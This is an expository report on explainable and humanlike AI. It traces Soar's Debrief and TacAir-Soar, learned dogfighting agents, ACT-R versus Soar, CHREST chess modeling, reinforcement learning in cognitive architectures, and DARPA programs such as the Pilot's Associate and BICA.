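Debrief can miss the reasons for a decision. If an agent turns for home because it is low on fuel and out of missiles, and either reason would have been enough, removing one at a time doesn't change the decision, so Debrief finds neither. Johnson points out that it can also miss a decision made because something was absent, unless the program records the absence as a fact.

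Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve found the explanations very helpful for checking the agent and building confidence in it. They often wanted to question the beliefs that Debrief mentioned, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. But Debrief had more than 1,700 rules, about as many as the simulated pilot was reported to have in 1995, and it covered only fights against one or two opponents. Chunking contributed more to the explanations than to the flying, since Debrief used it to learn another 500 to 1,000 rules in a typical session to help it remember and explain events.

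### Right actions for wrong reasons

In *Explaining Agent Behavior*, Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) of Soar Technology called the behavior of simulated forces "inscrutable to non-developer users." They added that Debrief had been too closely tied to the agent and had slowed it down. They built a separate program that watches an agent from outside and reconstructs its reasons from its trace and from written descriptions of air combat and the agent's design. This removes the load from the agent, but the explanation could be wrong if the description of the design is out of date.

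They tested the new version of the panel on six software testers and six people with experience programming agents. Everyone read a description of a correct intercept and then watched recordings of three flights. The agent flew correctly in one, chose the wrong missile in another, and started the intercept too early in the third. Half of each group had the full panel, and the other half had a simpler display without the agent's goals.

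Most people noticed mistakes that visibly changed what the aircraft did. Mistakes were hard or impossible to see from outside when the agent did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reason. People with the full panel detected mistakes more consistently and were better at describing what the agent was trying to do. The study had only twelve participants, and the company was testing its own product. The comparison also shows only that displaying goals is useful, and doesn't show whether using rules to choose them is.

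Taylor and colleagues used recordings partly because the live simulation rarely ran the same way twice, and small differences in timing could change what an agent did. A tester who had read every rule and watched a perfect flight might therefore see the agent fly differently on the next run, so reading the rules did not make the system as a whole legible.

The term "explainable artificial intelligence" came from work of this kind. In 2004 the team that built a military training game, following the example of MYCIN and Debrief, used it for their system that explained the behavior of simulated soldiers.

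### Pilots that learned to dogfight

Learned programs have since beaten people at one part of a fighter pilot's job. In August 2020 DARPA, the US defense research agency that had funded TacAir-Soar, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 against a single opponent, using only guns. The winner, from a small company, Heron Systems, was a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, or trial and error over an enormous number of simulated fights. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

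Soar Technology also entered but did not reach the last four. Entrants could use any method, so its result is little evidence of how TacAir-Soar's rules would have done. Heron's program won partly by flying in a way that people don't. It often attacked head-on, firing during close passes that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

The contest suited machine learning because each fight was short and had a clear winner, and a program could practice as often as its makers could pay for. The program also always had its opponent's exact position. Aiming a gun from a turning aircraft takes constant tiny corrections, which an expert would struggle to put into rules. By contrast, TacAir-Soar's specialty in 1995 was combat beyond visual range, in which a pilot picks among named tactics and often has some time to choose.

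A whole mission tests abilities that a dogfight doesn't. The pilot has to follow a briefing, talk to controllers, decide whether an unknown aircraft is hostile, and sometimes call off the final attack, as TacAir-Soar aircraft did at COYOTE when dust and cloud hid the target. A mission is also harder to score. At RoadRunner, TacAir-Soar's best days for kills were among its worst for reaching targets, so training a program to maximize kills would have rewarded the wrong behavior. Heron's victory and the 1997 missions don't show whether a learned program could have flown those missions or whether hand-written rules could win a dogfight.

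Learned pilots have moved from simulators into real aircraft. In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force first had them fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights under their control against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over. DARPA did not announce who won. In 2025, the defense companies Saab and Helsing tested a learned agent in a Gripen E fighter. The agent flew the aircraft in practice combat beyond visual range and signaled to the human pilot when to fire. Such combat is much closer than dogfighting to the intercepts that TacAir-Soar flew, although it is still only part of a mission.

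Soar Technology has also been moving toward learning. A 2022 product sheet, SoarTech's *AITeamMATE*, advertises a successor to TacAir-Soar for simulations and games, still built around a cognitive architecture. It calls the models "more trusted, more trustworthy" than they would otherwise be, but gives no test results. It lists combining the architecture's reasoning with deep reinforcement learning as the next step.

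## The 1990s to 2017: modeling people against performing well

TacAir-Soar's builders added delays to its cockpit actions, which made it imitate a human pilot more closely but act more slowly. Allen Newell had wanted one architecture to serve both as a theory of the mind and as a basis for general AI, and in 1990 he proposed Soar as a candidate. After he died in 1992, researchers increasingly pursued the two aims separately. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Laird writes that ACT-R is mainly for modeling human behavior and Soar is mainly for building capable agents, although people have used each for both purposes.

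### What human limits cost

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Suppose a model's goal is to move a disk from peg A to peg C, but a smaller disk is in the way and has to go to the spare peg, B. *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar* (Jones, Lebiere and Crossman, 2007) gives the rules for this step in both architectures.

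After the ACT-R model recalls the next smaller disk, one rule copies that disk into the goal and starts a memory search for the spare peg. When the search returns the peg, a second rule sets the goal of moving the disk to B. A typical Soar model already has all of these facts in working memory, so a single rule can propose the new goal.

| Limit in ACT-R | Effect on this step | In Soar |
|---|---|---|
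| One rule per cycle | Two rules take about 100 milliseconds instead of 50 | Many rules can fire at once, but Soar selects only one operator at a time |
| One item per buffer | The answer about the peg will overwrite the fact about the disk, so the first rule has to save the disk in the goal | Working memory has no size limit |
| Slow recall | The second rule has to wait for the answer | The facts are already available |
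| Forgetting | If recall fails, the second rule can't fire | Soar can drop neglected items from working memory, but programmers rarely use this option |

If recall takes 300 milliseconds, ACT-R needs about 400 milliseconds for a step that takes Soar about 50. ACT-R also makes mistakes that Soar avoids. Some ACT-R models of this puzzle make mistakes when they have to recall several earlier goals. People make mistakes at the same points, so the match is useful to a psychologist modeling people but not to someone who only wants the puzzle solved.

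Jones and colleagues think the designs of ACT-R and Soar are both too extreme. Even a slightly experienced player should know which peg is the third one without searching memory, but to build that into ACT-R, a modeler would have to write a separate rule for every pair of starting and finishing pegs. Some practical Soar programs, meanwhile, have hundreds of facts available at once, which no person could manage. In practical work, modelers also weaken ACT-R's limits by adding buffers to suit the task.

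The limits can also make a program harder to read. Suppose an agent should eat before it drinks. In Soar, one rule proposes eating if the agent is hungry, another proposes drinking if it is thirsty, and a third ranks eating above drinking. An ACT-R model that uses only rules has to search its memory for hunger, then for thirst only if the first search fails. No rule states that eating comes first, so a reader has to infer it from the order of the searches, much as BORROW's priority in the subtraction program had to be inferred from its place in the list.

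### Can a hard task make a program humanlike?

Jones and Laird argued in 1997 that modeling people and performing well conflict less than they seem to. They traced many of TacAir-Soar's humanlike features to the task. Military experts and manuals describe tactics as goals within goals, so the program's rules did too. Because a fight changes quickly, the program also needed rules that could interrupt a plan. If a target turned, one rule might calculate a new attack heading, another might determine that the target was now out of range of a Sidewinder missile, and a third might propose the longer-range Sparrow.

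Other features came from the need to save computing power. TacAir-Soar had to fly more than 200 aircraft at once on as few computers as possible. Jones and Laird expected to sacrifice some realism for speed, but found that each change for efficiency also seemed to make the program more like a person.

For example, the program slowed down when many aircraft were in view, because its input system calculated detailed geometry for all of them. The builders let the agent give each aircraft a low, medium or high level of attention, and the input system then calculated only what that level required. The agent also slowed down when its radar lost several aircraft at once and it had to estimate where each had gone, so the builders let it create a fake radar blip that the input system kept up to date.

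Jones and Laird conclude that a realistic cockpit, a demanding task and limited time constrain the design enough to support claims about how pilots must reason. The attention levels are their best example, though they say human attention probably works quite differently. The fake blips are a weaker example because they relieve the agent of work that a pilot might have to do mentally, and Jones and Laird suggest adding something similar to real radar displays. They also spent days designing a tool to predict where a bomb would land before experts told them that combat aircraft already had one. This suggests that the same calculation was hard for both the program and human pilots, but not that they reasoned alike.

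The experts who judged TacAir-Soar saw only its maneuvers, weapons use and radio messages, so they could not compare its reasoning with a pilot's. Time pressure also does not always produce humanlike behavior. The neural network that won the AlphaDogfight Trials had to decide quickly too, yet its head-on attacks were not humanlike. Jones and Laird could fairly reply that the network had better information than a pilot in a real cockpit. Their argument therefore depends heavily on someone choosing to give the program human inputs and controls.

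### Chess masters and chess machines

Chess allows a clearer comparison because it has an objective measure of performance and psychologists have studied its players for decades. A grandmaster considers only about a hundred positions when choosing a move. Strong amateurs consider about as many but choose worse moves. The two groups differ much more in their memory for positions. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a grandmaster can put almost every piece back in place.

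The usual explanation is that masters recognize familiar groups of pieces, and that these patterns suggest good moves. CHREST, a program by the psychologist Fernand Gobet and colleagues, learns such patterns from chess positions and uses them to reconstruct positions it has seen briefly. Gobet and Simon compared a simulation with an experiment on people and found support for the common estimate that a master knows about 50,000 patterns. People remembered mirror-image positions less well, which suggests that they remember each pattern as being on particular squares.

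Psychologists had long believed that chess masters lose their advantage in recalling positions when the pieces are placed at random. Gobet's *Memory for the Meaningless* (1998) reports that some advantage remains and that CHREST reproduces it. A player who knows more patterns is more likely to find one by chance in a random position. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* varied the viewing time from 1 to 60 seconds, and strong players recalled both real and random positions better than weak players did, as CHREST predicted.

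CHREST modeled beginners less accurately. For *In Search of Templates* (2001), Gobet and Jackson trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorize positions over 15 sessions. The program improved in the same general way as they did, but it learned too slowly and its largest patterns were too small.

Critics also think it leaves out understanding. Linhares and Freitas (2010) call its method rote memorization and argue that players' patterns must have meaning, such as pressure on a piece or control of an open file. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes later research by Lane and Chang, who found that players with more chess knowledge remember positions better, regardless of how many positions they have seen.

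CHREST did well at recall but was not a strong chess player. A related program, CHUMP, chose moves by recognizing patterns without looking ahead, and it played weakly. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining more than 100 million positions a second.

Deep Blue scored chess positions using features that people had designed, with advice from grandmasters, and could read. But its search was too large for anyone to check by hand. Deep Blue shows that a program can be partly readable without reasoning like a person.

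Grandmasters play superbly while considering only a hundred positions, so this contest doesn't prove that humanlike chess has to be weak. CHREST's builders were also trying to explain memory, not beat Kasparov. But nobody had managed to write down the judgment grandmasters use to choose those positions, and later programs got much of their judgment from trained neural networks.

### When human limits are worth copying

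Some psychologists argue that human limits are sensible responses to a shortage of time and computing power. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call their version of this approach resource-rational analysis. They work out what a mind should do if every computation uses up some of that time and power, then compare the answer with what people do.

Suppose a person has to choose between two options again and again. Each memory they recall has a 70% chance of favoring the better option. They can follow a single memory or the majority of several, and acting on each choice takes one second. The last two columns show the number of right choices minus wrong choices per minute:

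| Memories per choice | Accuracy | If each recall takes 1 second | If each recall takes 1 millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 78% | 8.5 | 34.0 |
| 5 | 84% | 6.7 | 40.2 |

Acting on one memory looks careless, but it is the best policy when recall is slow enough that consulting several would take too long. Resource-rational analysis can therefore explain why people take shortcuts, but it also provides a reason not to build the same shortcuts into a faster machine. The same applies to TacAir-Soar's levels of attention, which saved time on 1990s computers but might not be worth having on faster ones.

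ACT-R's limits can also be useful to a machine if memory access still takes substantial time or computation. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes ACT-R's buffers and learned rule values as a solution to bounded memory access, not as a general way to store information. Even a fast program with a huge memory has to decide what to look at next. But an engineer has no particular reason to choose the human limit over one that suits the machine.

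The case for building in human limits is stronger when the goal is humanlike behavior. Jones and Laird worried that a simulated pilot might be "too good", since computers can instantly make some decisions that people make slowly. Trainees who practiced against it might learn to expect things no enemy pilot could do. A car designer who wants to know whether drivers can safely use a new menu also needs a model as slow and distractible as a driver, because the results from a faster, more accurate model would be wrong.

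### Trying to score both aims

In 2003 Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who also worked on ACT-R, proposed what they called the Newell test. It has twelve criteria based on lists that Newell had published in 1980 and 1990. They used it to grade ACT-R and classical connectionism, a family of relatively simple neural network models of the mind:

| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Mixed | Better |
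| Real-time performance | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behavior | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development in childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Fit with the brain | Best | Worse |

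The grades compare each theory's record on one criterion with its own record on the others, so the table doesn't show which theory is better overall. Anderson and Lebiere chose this method because they thought it made no sense to grade their own theory in competition with another.

ACT-R did best on real-time performance because its models predict how long each step takes. On language, it had only scattered models of particular phenomena, and it was unclear whether it could process sentences as fast as people do. No ACT-R model had come close to using as much knowledge as a person has. Anderson and Lebiere also wrote that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college admissions test. Large language models, a later kind of neural network, now score well on it.

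The Newell test sets a minimum for performance. Under the test, a theory of human chess must be able to play chess, at least in principle, but it doesn't have to play as well as Deep Blue. The test also has no criterion for whether people can read a system or predict its behavior. In a commentary on the test, Clancey recommended paying more attention to slips and other odd behavior, because they reveal an architecture's limits. That change would improve the test as a measure of psychology but not of whether a program is useful.

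In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom tried to establish what the leading architectures had in common. Their common model of cognition, which they first called a standard model of the mind, has a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and modules for perception and movement. It runs in cycles of about 50 milliseconds and selects a single action in each. Planning and language come from long sequences of these cycles, not from separate modules.

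This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Soar and ACT-R both descend from Newell and Simon's production systems. Kieras, who developed the rival architecture EPIC, objected that the model's limits on attention and on doing more than one thing at a time were unjustified, and that dropping them would admit more plausible architectures. He also pointed out that the model left some important characteristics of working memory unspecified. Laird considers the organization of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between ACT-R and Soar.

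Partly because of that difference, no program can automatically convert a Soar model into an ACT-R model or the reverse. Laird suggests a compromise that would combine Soar's operators with a small working memory and perhaps one extra buffer for information about an impasse. He leaves open whether such a system could still do the complex reasoning that Soar does, and whether it would match human limits.

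## 1998 to 2015: adding statistics and reinforcement learning

ACT-R and Soar treat human limits differently, but both had trouble with choices that nobody could put into a rule. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. Its programmer can easily write a rule against hitting the table, but probably doesn't know whether the robot should turn or drive forward when the cup is 40 centimeters away and 15 degrees to the left. Sensor noise makes this worse, because a rule that tests for an obstacle treats a false reading like a true one, even if the sensor is wrong one time in five.

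Nason and Laird write in *Soar-RL* that purely symbolic processing is inadequate, or at least extremely inefficient, for handling probabilities and numeric rewards. Soar and ACT-R both came to use reinforcement learning, in which a program attaches numbers to its options and adjusts them based on the rewards that follow. In *Reinforcement Learning for Production-Based Cognitive Models*, Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2020) distinguish learning new rules from learning how to order rules. Soar's chunking and ACT-R's merging of rules produce new rules, while the learned numbers help order existing ones.

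### Utility in ACT-R

The 1998 version of ACT-R ranked competing rules by a simple formula:

```
E = P × G − C
```

P is the probability that using the rule leads to the goal, C is the expected time required, and G is how much time the goal is worth. The programmer set G, and ACT-R learned P and C from experience. If a goal is worth 20 seconds, a slow, reliable rule (P = 0.9, C = 5) and a fast, unreliable one (P = 0.7, C = 1) both score 13.

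Later versions replaced this with a single learned number, the rule's utility, U:

```
U ← U + α(R − U)
```

R is the reward minus the time since the rule fired, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a simulated child has one rule for adding 3 and 4 by counting and another for recalling the answer, and both start with a utility of 5. A correct answer gives a reward of 10. Counting takes 4 seconds, so R is 6, and with α at 0.2 the utility of counting rises to 5.2. Recall takes 1 second, so R is 9 and its utility rises to 5.8. ACT-R adds noise to the utilities and fires the matching rule with the highest result, so it will now recall the answer more often than it counts.

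The newer formula is simpler but less legible, because it combines a rule's success and speed into a single utility. With the older formula, a person could look up P and C to see whether a rule scored badly because it often failed or because it was slow.

### Several numbers for one choice in Soar

Soar's version attaches numbers to preferences for operators. Several rules can each contribute a number for the same operator, and Soar adds them up to estimate the total future reward from choosing it. Soar then chooses at random, favoring operators with higher totals, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favors them. If two operators have totals of 1 and 0, Soar picks the better one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.25.

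After each choice, Soar compares its estimate with what happened next:

```
change = α × (reward + γ × next total − current total)
```

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It includes the next operator's total because an operator can be worth choosing for what it leads to. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, Soar divides the change equally among the rules that contributed to the total.

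Suppose two rules favor moving forward. CLEAR contributes 0.3 if the path is clear, and AHEAD contributes 0.1 if the goal is straight ahead. The robot moves forward, reaches the goal and receives a final reward of 1. The total was 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.2 the change is 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12, and each rule gains 0.06. The table also shows what would happen if the rules had started with different numbers:

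| | Start | After one update | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| AHEAD | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| CLEAR, other start | 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| AHEAD, other start | −0.5 | −0.44 | −0.2 |
| Total, other start | 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The robot behaves identically in both cases as long as the two rules always apply together. But someone who read only AHEAD would conclude in one case that facing the goal is a reason to move forward, and in the other that it is a reason not to. Only experience of situations where one rule applies without the other can separate their effects.

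Dividing an update equally among rules can also change the wrong rule. In an example from Nason and Laird, an agent in a maze has one rule that gives going east from square C5 a value of −0.82 and another that gives going east toward a monster a value of −5. If the next update is −1, each rule gets half of it, and the values become −1.32 and −5.5. The C5 rule's value falls even if the monster did all the damage, so the agent becomes slightly less likely to go east from C5 after the monster has gone. Later trips without a monster can correct this.

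### Cannibals and food pellets

Nason and Laird tested the method on two small tasks, with chunking turned off. In the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, a boat has to take everyone across a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The agent received a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and had a separate rule for every possible move in every situation. By the end of 500 attempts, it usually solved the puzzle. Its remaining mistakes came from randomness in its choices.

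The researchers then wrote one ordinary rule that marked undoing the previous move as the worst option, and learning became much faster. The scale on the chart of moves per attempt goes up to 250 without the rule, but only to about 50 with it. The learned numbers therefore worked better with a readable rule than alone.

The other task was Eaters, a game like Pac-Man in which bonus food is worth 10, normal food 5 and an empty square nothing. One agent learned only three numbers, one for moving to each kind of square. Another also learned 56 numbers for what it could reach on the following move. Both trained for 20 runs of 600 moves. Nason and Laird then turned learning off and compared them with an agent that moved at random and one with hand-written rules to prefer bonus food, then normal food, then empty squares.

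Both learning agents easily beat the random one. The three-number agent performed exactly as well as the hand-written one because it had learned the same ranking: 50.12 for bonus food, 29.38 for normal food and 5.66 for an empty square. The agent with 59 numbers did slightly better than either. But no hand-written agent looked two moves ahead, so the experiment can't show that learning beat the best rules a person could have written.

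The numbers were hard to interpret even in this simple game. Bonus food had a value of about 50 rather than 10 because the number included food the agent expected to eat later. Moving to an empty square had a value of 5.66 in one agent but 14.5 in the other, although the rule's conditions were the same. The second agent always added another number for the next move, such as −6.6 for normal food beyond the empty square or −13.8 for a wall. The total was correctly higher for food (7.9) than for a wall (0.7), but a reader who saw only the −6.6 might think the agent had learned to avoid food.

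### Dice and Mario

Liar's dice is a better test of reasoning about uncertainty because players can't see each other's dice. As Soar's *Dice* describes the game, players hide five dice each and take turns either raising a bid on how many dice on the table show a certain face or challenging the previous bid. In 2011 Laird, Nate Derbinsky and Miller Tinkerhess built several Soar players with different combinations of probability calculations, hand-written heuristics, models of the opponent and learning.

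Suppose two players are left, one of them bids four sixes, and the other holds two sixes. If no face is wild, the bid is true only if at least two of the bidder's five dice are sixes. The chance of this is 20%, so a challenge should win 80% of the time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, challenging is worth about 0.6. A Soar player can calculate this value in a subproblem, and chunking then stores the result as a rule with a starting value of 0.6. Laird explains that reinforcement learning can then adjust such values.

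Adjusting the value is useful because people don't bid at random. Somebody who bids four sixes probably holds some, so the value of a challenge might fall to 0.2 after many games. The original value came from a calculation that anyone could check. The new value also reflects the habits of past opponents, and nothing in the rule separates the two influences. Comparing Soar players can show what each ingredient adds, but not whether Soar plays better or worse than a program built another way.

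Chunking and learned numbers can also interfere with each other. Chunking relies on a subproblem always producing the same result, but a choice based on learned numbers is partly random and may be poor early on. Laird reports that Soar therefore doesn't use chunking when decisions depend on numeric preferences. The plan is to allow it once Soar has enough experience that the new rule is very likely to be correct.

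Infinite Mario, a version of the Super Mario game, has far more situations than either of Nason and Laird's tasks. If a screen had 100 squares, each either empty or blocked, there would be about 10^30 possible screens, far too many to learn a number for each. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Mario*, Mohan and Laird (2010) instead described the game by its objects and how they relate to each other. An agent that learns to jump when a monster is close ahead can do so anywhere on the screen.

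Mohan and Laird (2011), in *An Object-Oriented Approach to Reinforcement Learning in an Action Game*, divided the learning problem into two parts, learning how to behave toward an object and learning which basic action to take. They got promising results in some instances of the game and identified problems that might affect learning. As in earlier programs with hand-prepared inputs, people had already decided what the agent should notice, which made the task easier to learn and the rules easier to read.

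In a report on the *30th Soar workshop*, an attendee judged Soar less capable at reinforcement learning than the best research in that field, but more capable at symbolic processing, its specialty.

### Three deeper mixtures

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun went beyond attaching numbers to rules. His architecture, CLARION, combines an explicit level of readable rules with an implicit level of neural networks. Both levels can recommend an action, and CLARION either combines their recommendations or follows one level. If an action recommended by a network succeeds, CLARION can write a rule for taking that action in that situation. It then broadens the rule if the rule keeps working and narrows it if the rule fails.

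This lets people read rules that describe a skill a network learned, but the rules may not explain a particular action. A simulated vehicle might have a rule to turn left when there is a mine on the right, but turn left because its network responded to something else. To know whether the rule or the network was responsible, a person would have to see how CLARION combined the two levels on that occasion.

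Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's original builders, rebuilt the architecture's foundations in Sigma using factor graphs, which are graphical models that break a large calculation about many variables into small functions of a few variables each. Suppose one function gives a 20% chance of rain, and another gives a 90% chance that the road is wet if it has rained and 10% if it hasn't. If Sigma observes a wet road, it multiplies these to get 0.18 for rain and 0.08 for no rain, so the probability of rain is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Sigma does this by passing results around the graph, and it can use the same method to match if-then rules, retrieve facts and process perception.

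A person can read each small function, and probabilities have a clearer meaning than Soar's learned totals. But in a large graph, an answer may depend on results from many functions at once, so there may be no single rule that explains it. This weakens step legibility even when every part has an accurate name.

In a system called SAL, researchers joined ACT-R to Leabra, a neural model of the brain developed by Randall O'Reilly. Leabra recognized objects in a simulated environment and passed their names to ACT-R, which kept track of the goal and directed the search. This design follows Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in learned detectors. ACT-R's rules remain as readable as before, but reading them doesn't show why Leabra mistakes one object for another.

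The link between ACT-R and neural models can also be looser. Lebiere and colleagues (2013) built a model, in a hybrid architecture, of how intelligence analysts weigh evidence, and argued that its structure and mechanisms corresponded to those of neural models.

### What a number leaves out

Soar's learned numbers are easy to inspect. The Soar tutorial has beginners print them, run a simple agent 20 more times, and watch the number for moving right rise while the number for moving left falls. The agent's choices change accordingly. This is good step legibility, but the numbers don't record which experiences produced them. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also came without a reason, but a doctor could have supplied one, whereas a learned value of −13.8 doesn't correspond to anything a doctor or a pilot knows.

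Without a record of how Soar learned a rule's number, mistakes can be hard to spot. Soar's manual warns that if a program doesn't remove a reward from working memory, Soar collects it again on every cycle, so a reward of 1 left in place for three cycles counts as 3. The rule that benefits still reads sensibly, and its inflated number looks like any other. Programmers can label each reward with its source, and a log of every update would show where a number came from. But Soar ignores the labels when it learns, and a long log might be no easier to understand than the number.

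Written rules still limit what the numbers can do. The three numbers in the simplest Eaters agent can only rank three kinds of square. Leaving out ties, there are six possible rankings, so a tester could try them all before the agent had learned anything. Training could not make the agent respond to the time of day, because none of its rules tests the time. If the agent starts avoiding food, a programmer knows which three numbers to check.

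Written preferences can also overrule learned ones, because Soar uses the numbers only if its other preferences don't settle the choice. Laird therefore recommends ordinary rules to keep a robot from colliding with things, and reinforcement learning for choices where there is real uncertainty. If those rules are correct and the robot's sensors work, nothing it learns about speed can make it choose a forbidden move.

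These limits provide much less protection as the number of rules grows. The 59 numbers in the other Eaters agent can combine into as many as 168 totals, and nobody could test every way to rank them. The manual describes a 1,000-by-1,000 grid where four possible moves per square would require 4 million rules. Soar can generate such rules from a template as it encounters new situations, so a person may have written only one of them.

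Model checking may help with some of these programs. Soar's *Publications* lists a 2026 paper by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues on translating Soar models that involve chance into the language of PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. But a result obtained with one set of numbers may not hold after the agent learns new ones.

Researchers have also wanted to relax the limits. The project slides *Extending Semantic and Episodic Memory* describe a plan for Soar to learn in unfamiliar tasks with very large numbers of situations, where no one knows beforehand which features matter most. Such a program would be more useful on problems its builders don't understand, but the builders would also know less about what it could learn.

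## Government programs for humanlike architectures, 1983 to 2026

The US military paid for TacAir-Soar, which flew in the 1997 exercise, and for several larger attempts at humanlike or readable AI. These programs provide less evidence than one would hope about whether the approach delivered what its supporters promised, even though government sponsors normally state an aim, a budget and a test before work begins. This is partly because the most ambitious one ended before anyone ran its tests.

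### Strategic Computing and the Pilot's Associate

Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Its planners chose three military uses: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a system to help the Navy manage battles, and the Pilot's Associate, which would advise fighter pilots.

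Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas led the two Pilot's Associate teams, which began work in 1986. They built cooperating expert systems that tracked the aircraft's condition, assessed threats, planned the mission and suggested tactics. Lockheed's version also inferred what the pilot was trying to do by matching the pilot's actions to a written network of goals and plans, much as a cognitive tutor matches a student's steps to its rules. If the pilot seemed to be evading a missile, the program could clear less urgent information from the displays. The companies demonstrated their systems in simulators, but the Air Force never put one into service. The Army tried a similar system for helicopters in the 1990s.

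The wider initiative suffered after Jacob Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987. He regarded expert systems as merely clever programming and cut AI funding sharply. He based the cuts on his own judgment rather than a test, although XCON's maintenance problems suggest he had some grounds for that judgment.

DARPA returned to readable knowledge in the late 1990s with High-Performance Knowledge Bases, a three-year, $34 million program to develop tools for building collections of about a million rules and facts. The program did not try to copy the mind. Its testers wrote question templates, such as what risks a given country would face if it attacked a given target, and software filled in the details. The templates could produce billions of questions, so the teams could not prepare an answer to each one. Few tests of cognitive architectures have guarded so well against programs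 tailored to the test.

### What BICA's teams designed

Brachman and Lemnios (2002), in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, announced a push toward computers that reason and learn. The part closest to this report's subject was Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA). In the call for proposals, quoted in *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), DARPA asked for theories and architectures of human cognition based on psychology and brain science. The call came with a list of about 400 human abilities, from frustration to learning about tastes.

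The design phase began in October 2005 with a budget of about $9.5 million. DARPA planned to follow it with a five-year building phase costing $50 million to $100 million, according to Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) counts eight teams. Their plans had little in common:

| Researchers | Plan |
|---|---|
| Randall O'Reilly, University of Colorado | Join existing neural models of three brain areas into one architecture |
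| Mark Gluck, Rutgers University | Build a model of the hippocampus that links sensation, memory and action |
| Richard Granger, University of California, Irvine | Work out the mind's basic steps from the brain's circuits |
| University of Maryland | Build an agent with many of a child's abilities and little built-in knowledge |
| John Laird, University of Michigan | Explore how emotions shape decisions |

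The people involved also disagreed about the goal. In Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*, O'Reilly describes the long-term aim as finally solving the problem of AI. David Gunning, who managed the program for DARPA, says in the same article that the aim was better software for specific applications, not a general system that thinks like a person.

O'Reilly also said that traditional symbolic methods would not be enough. His own models were neural networks, which could recognize 100 everyday objects from different angles and distances. Even judged by its plans, BICA is a poor precedent for legible AI, because some of its teams were trying to make their systems more humanlike by moving away from readable rules.

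### A decathlon for a two-year-old

Shane Mueller, a psychologist on the program, helped design its tests. His paper *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* describes three kinds. Challenge scenarios would require many abilities at once. A "cognitive decathlon" of about 20 smaller tasks would test those abilities separately, and a third set of tests would compare the system's workings with the brain's. The decathlon covered vision, search, hand control, memory, language and simple movement, and the target was the performance of a typical two-year-old.

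Mueller distinguishes several levels of likeness to people. Suppose an agent has to remember a list of 15 words:

| Level | What the agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Competence | Recall at least as many words as a person does |
| Resemblance | Show the main human patterns, such as recalling the first and last words best |
| Verisimilitude | Produce results that nobody could pick out from a set of human ones |
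| Distribution | Over many runs, vary as much as different people do |

BICA's agents would at first have needed only to perform tasks competently, and later to resemble people as well. This was a sensible way to separate performance from modeling people. The test designers also wanted a single system to do every task and to learn its skills, which would have stopped a team from writing 20 small programs and joining them together.

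Success on some of the tasks would have been weak evidence of humanlike reasoning. In one, the agent had to visit several lights in a room by a short route. Mueller notes that people find routes only about 5% longer than the shortest without trying every possibility, and suggests that they rely on their visual system. But ordinary computer heuristics also find nearly optimal routes quickly, so a good route wouldn't show that the agent had found it as a person would. In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon*, Simpson and Twardy compared the tasks with a standard model of human intelligence and proposed more tests for abilities the tasks didn't cover.

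None of the three kinds of test measured whether a person could read the system, predict its behavior or change it safely, so a completely opaque agent could have passed them all.

### Why DARPA did not build it

Participants heard rumors in late 2006 that the program was over. In March 2007 Gunning confirmed to Coughlin that DARPA would not go ahead with the building phase. A spokeswoman cited "changing priorities." She said the agency reviews its programs every 18 months, considering resources and technical progress, but didn't say which had mattered in this case.

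Many later accounts say DARPA found the plan too ambitious. *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007) offers this only as speculation, and Gluck told Coughlin it was hard to know. O'Reilly conceded that progress would have been difficult to measure. That may have counted against the program, but Mueller's group had already designed a detailed set of tests.

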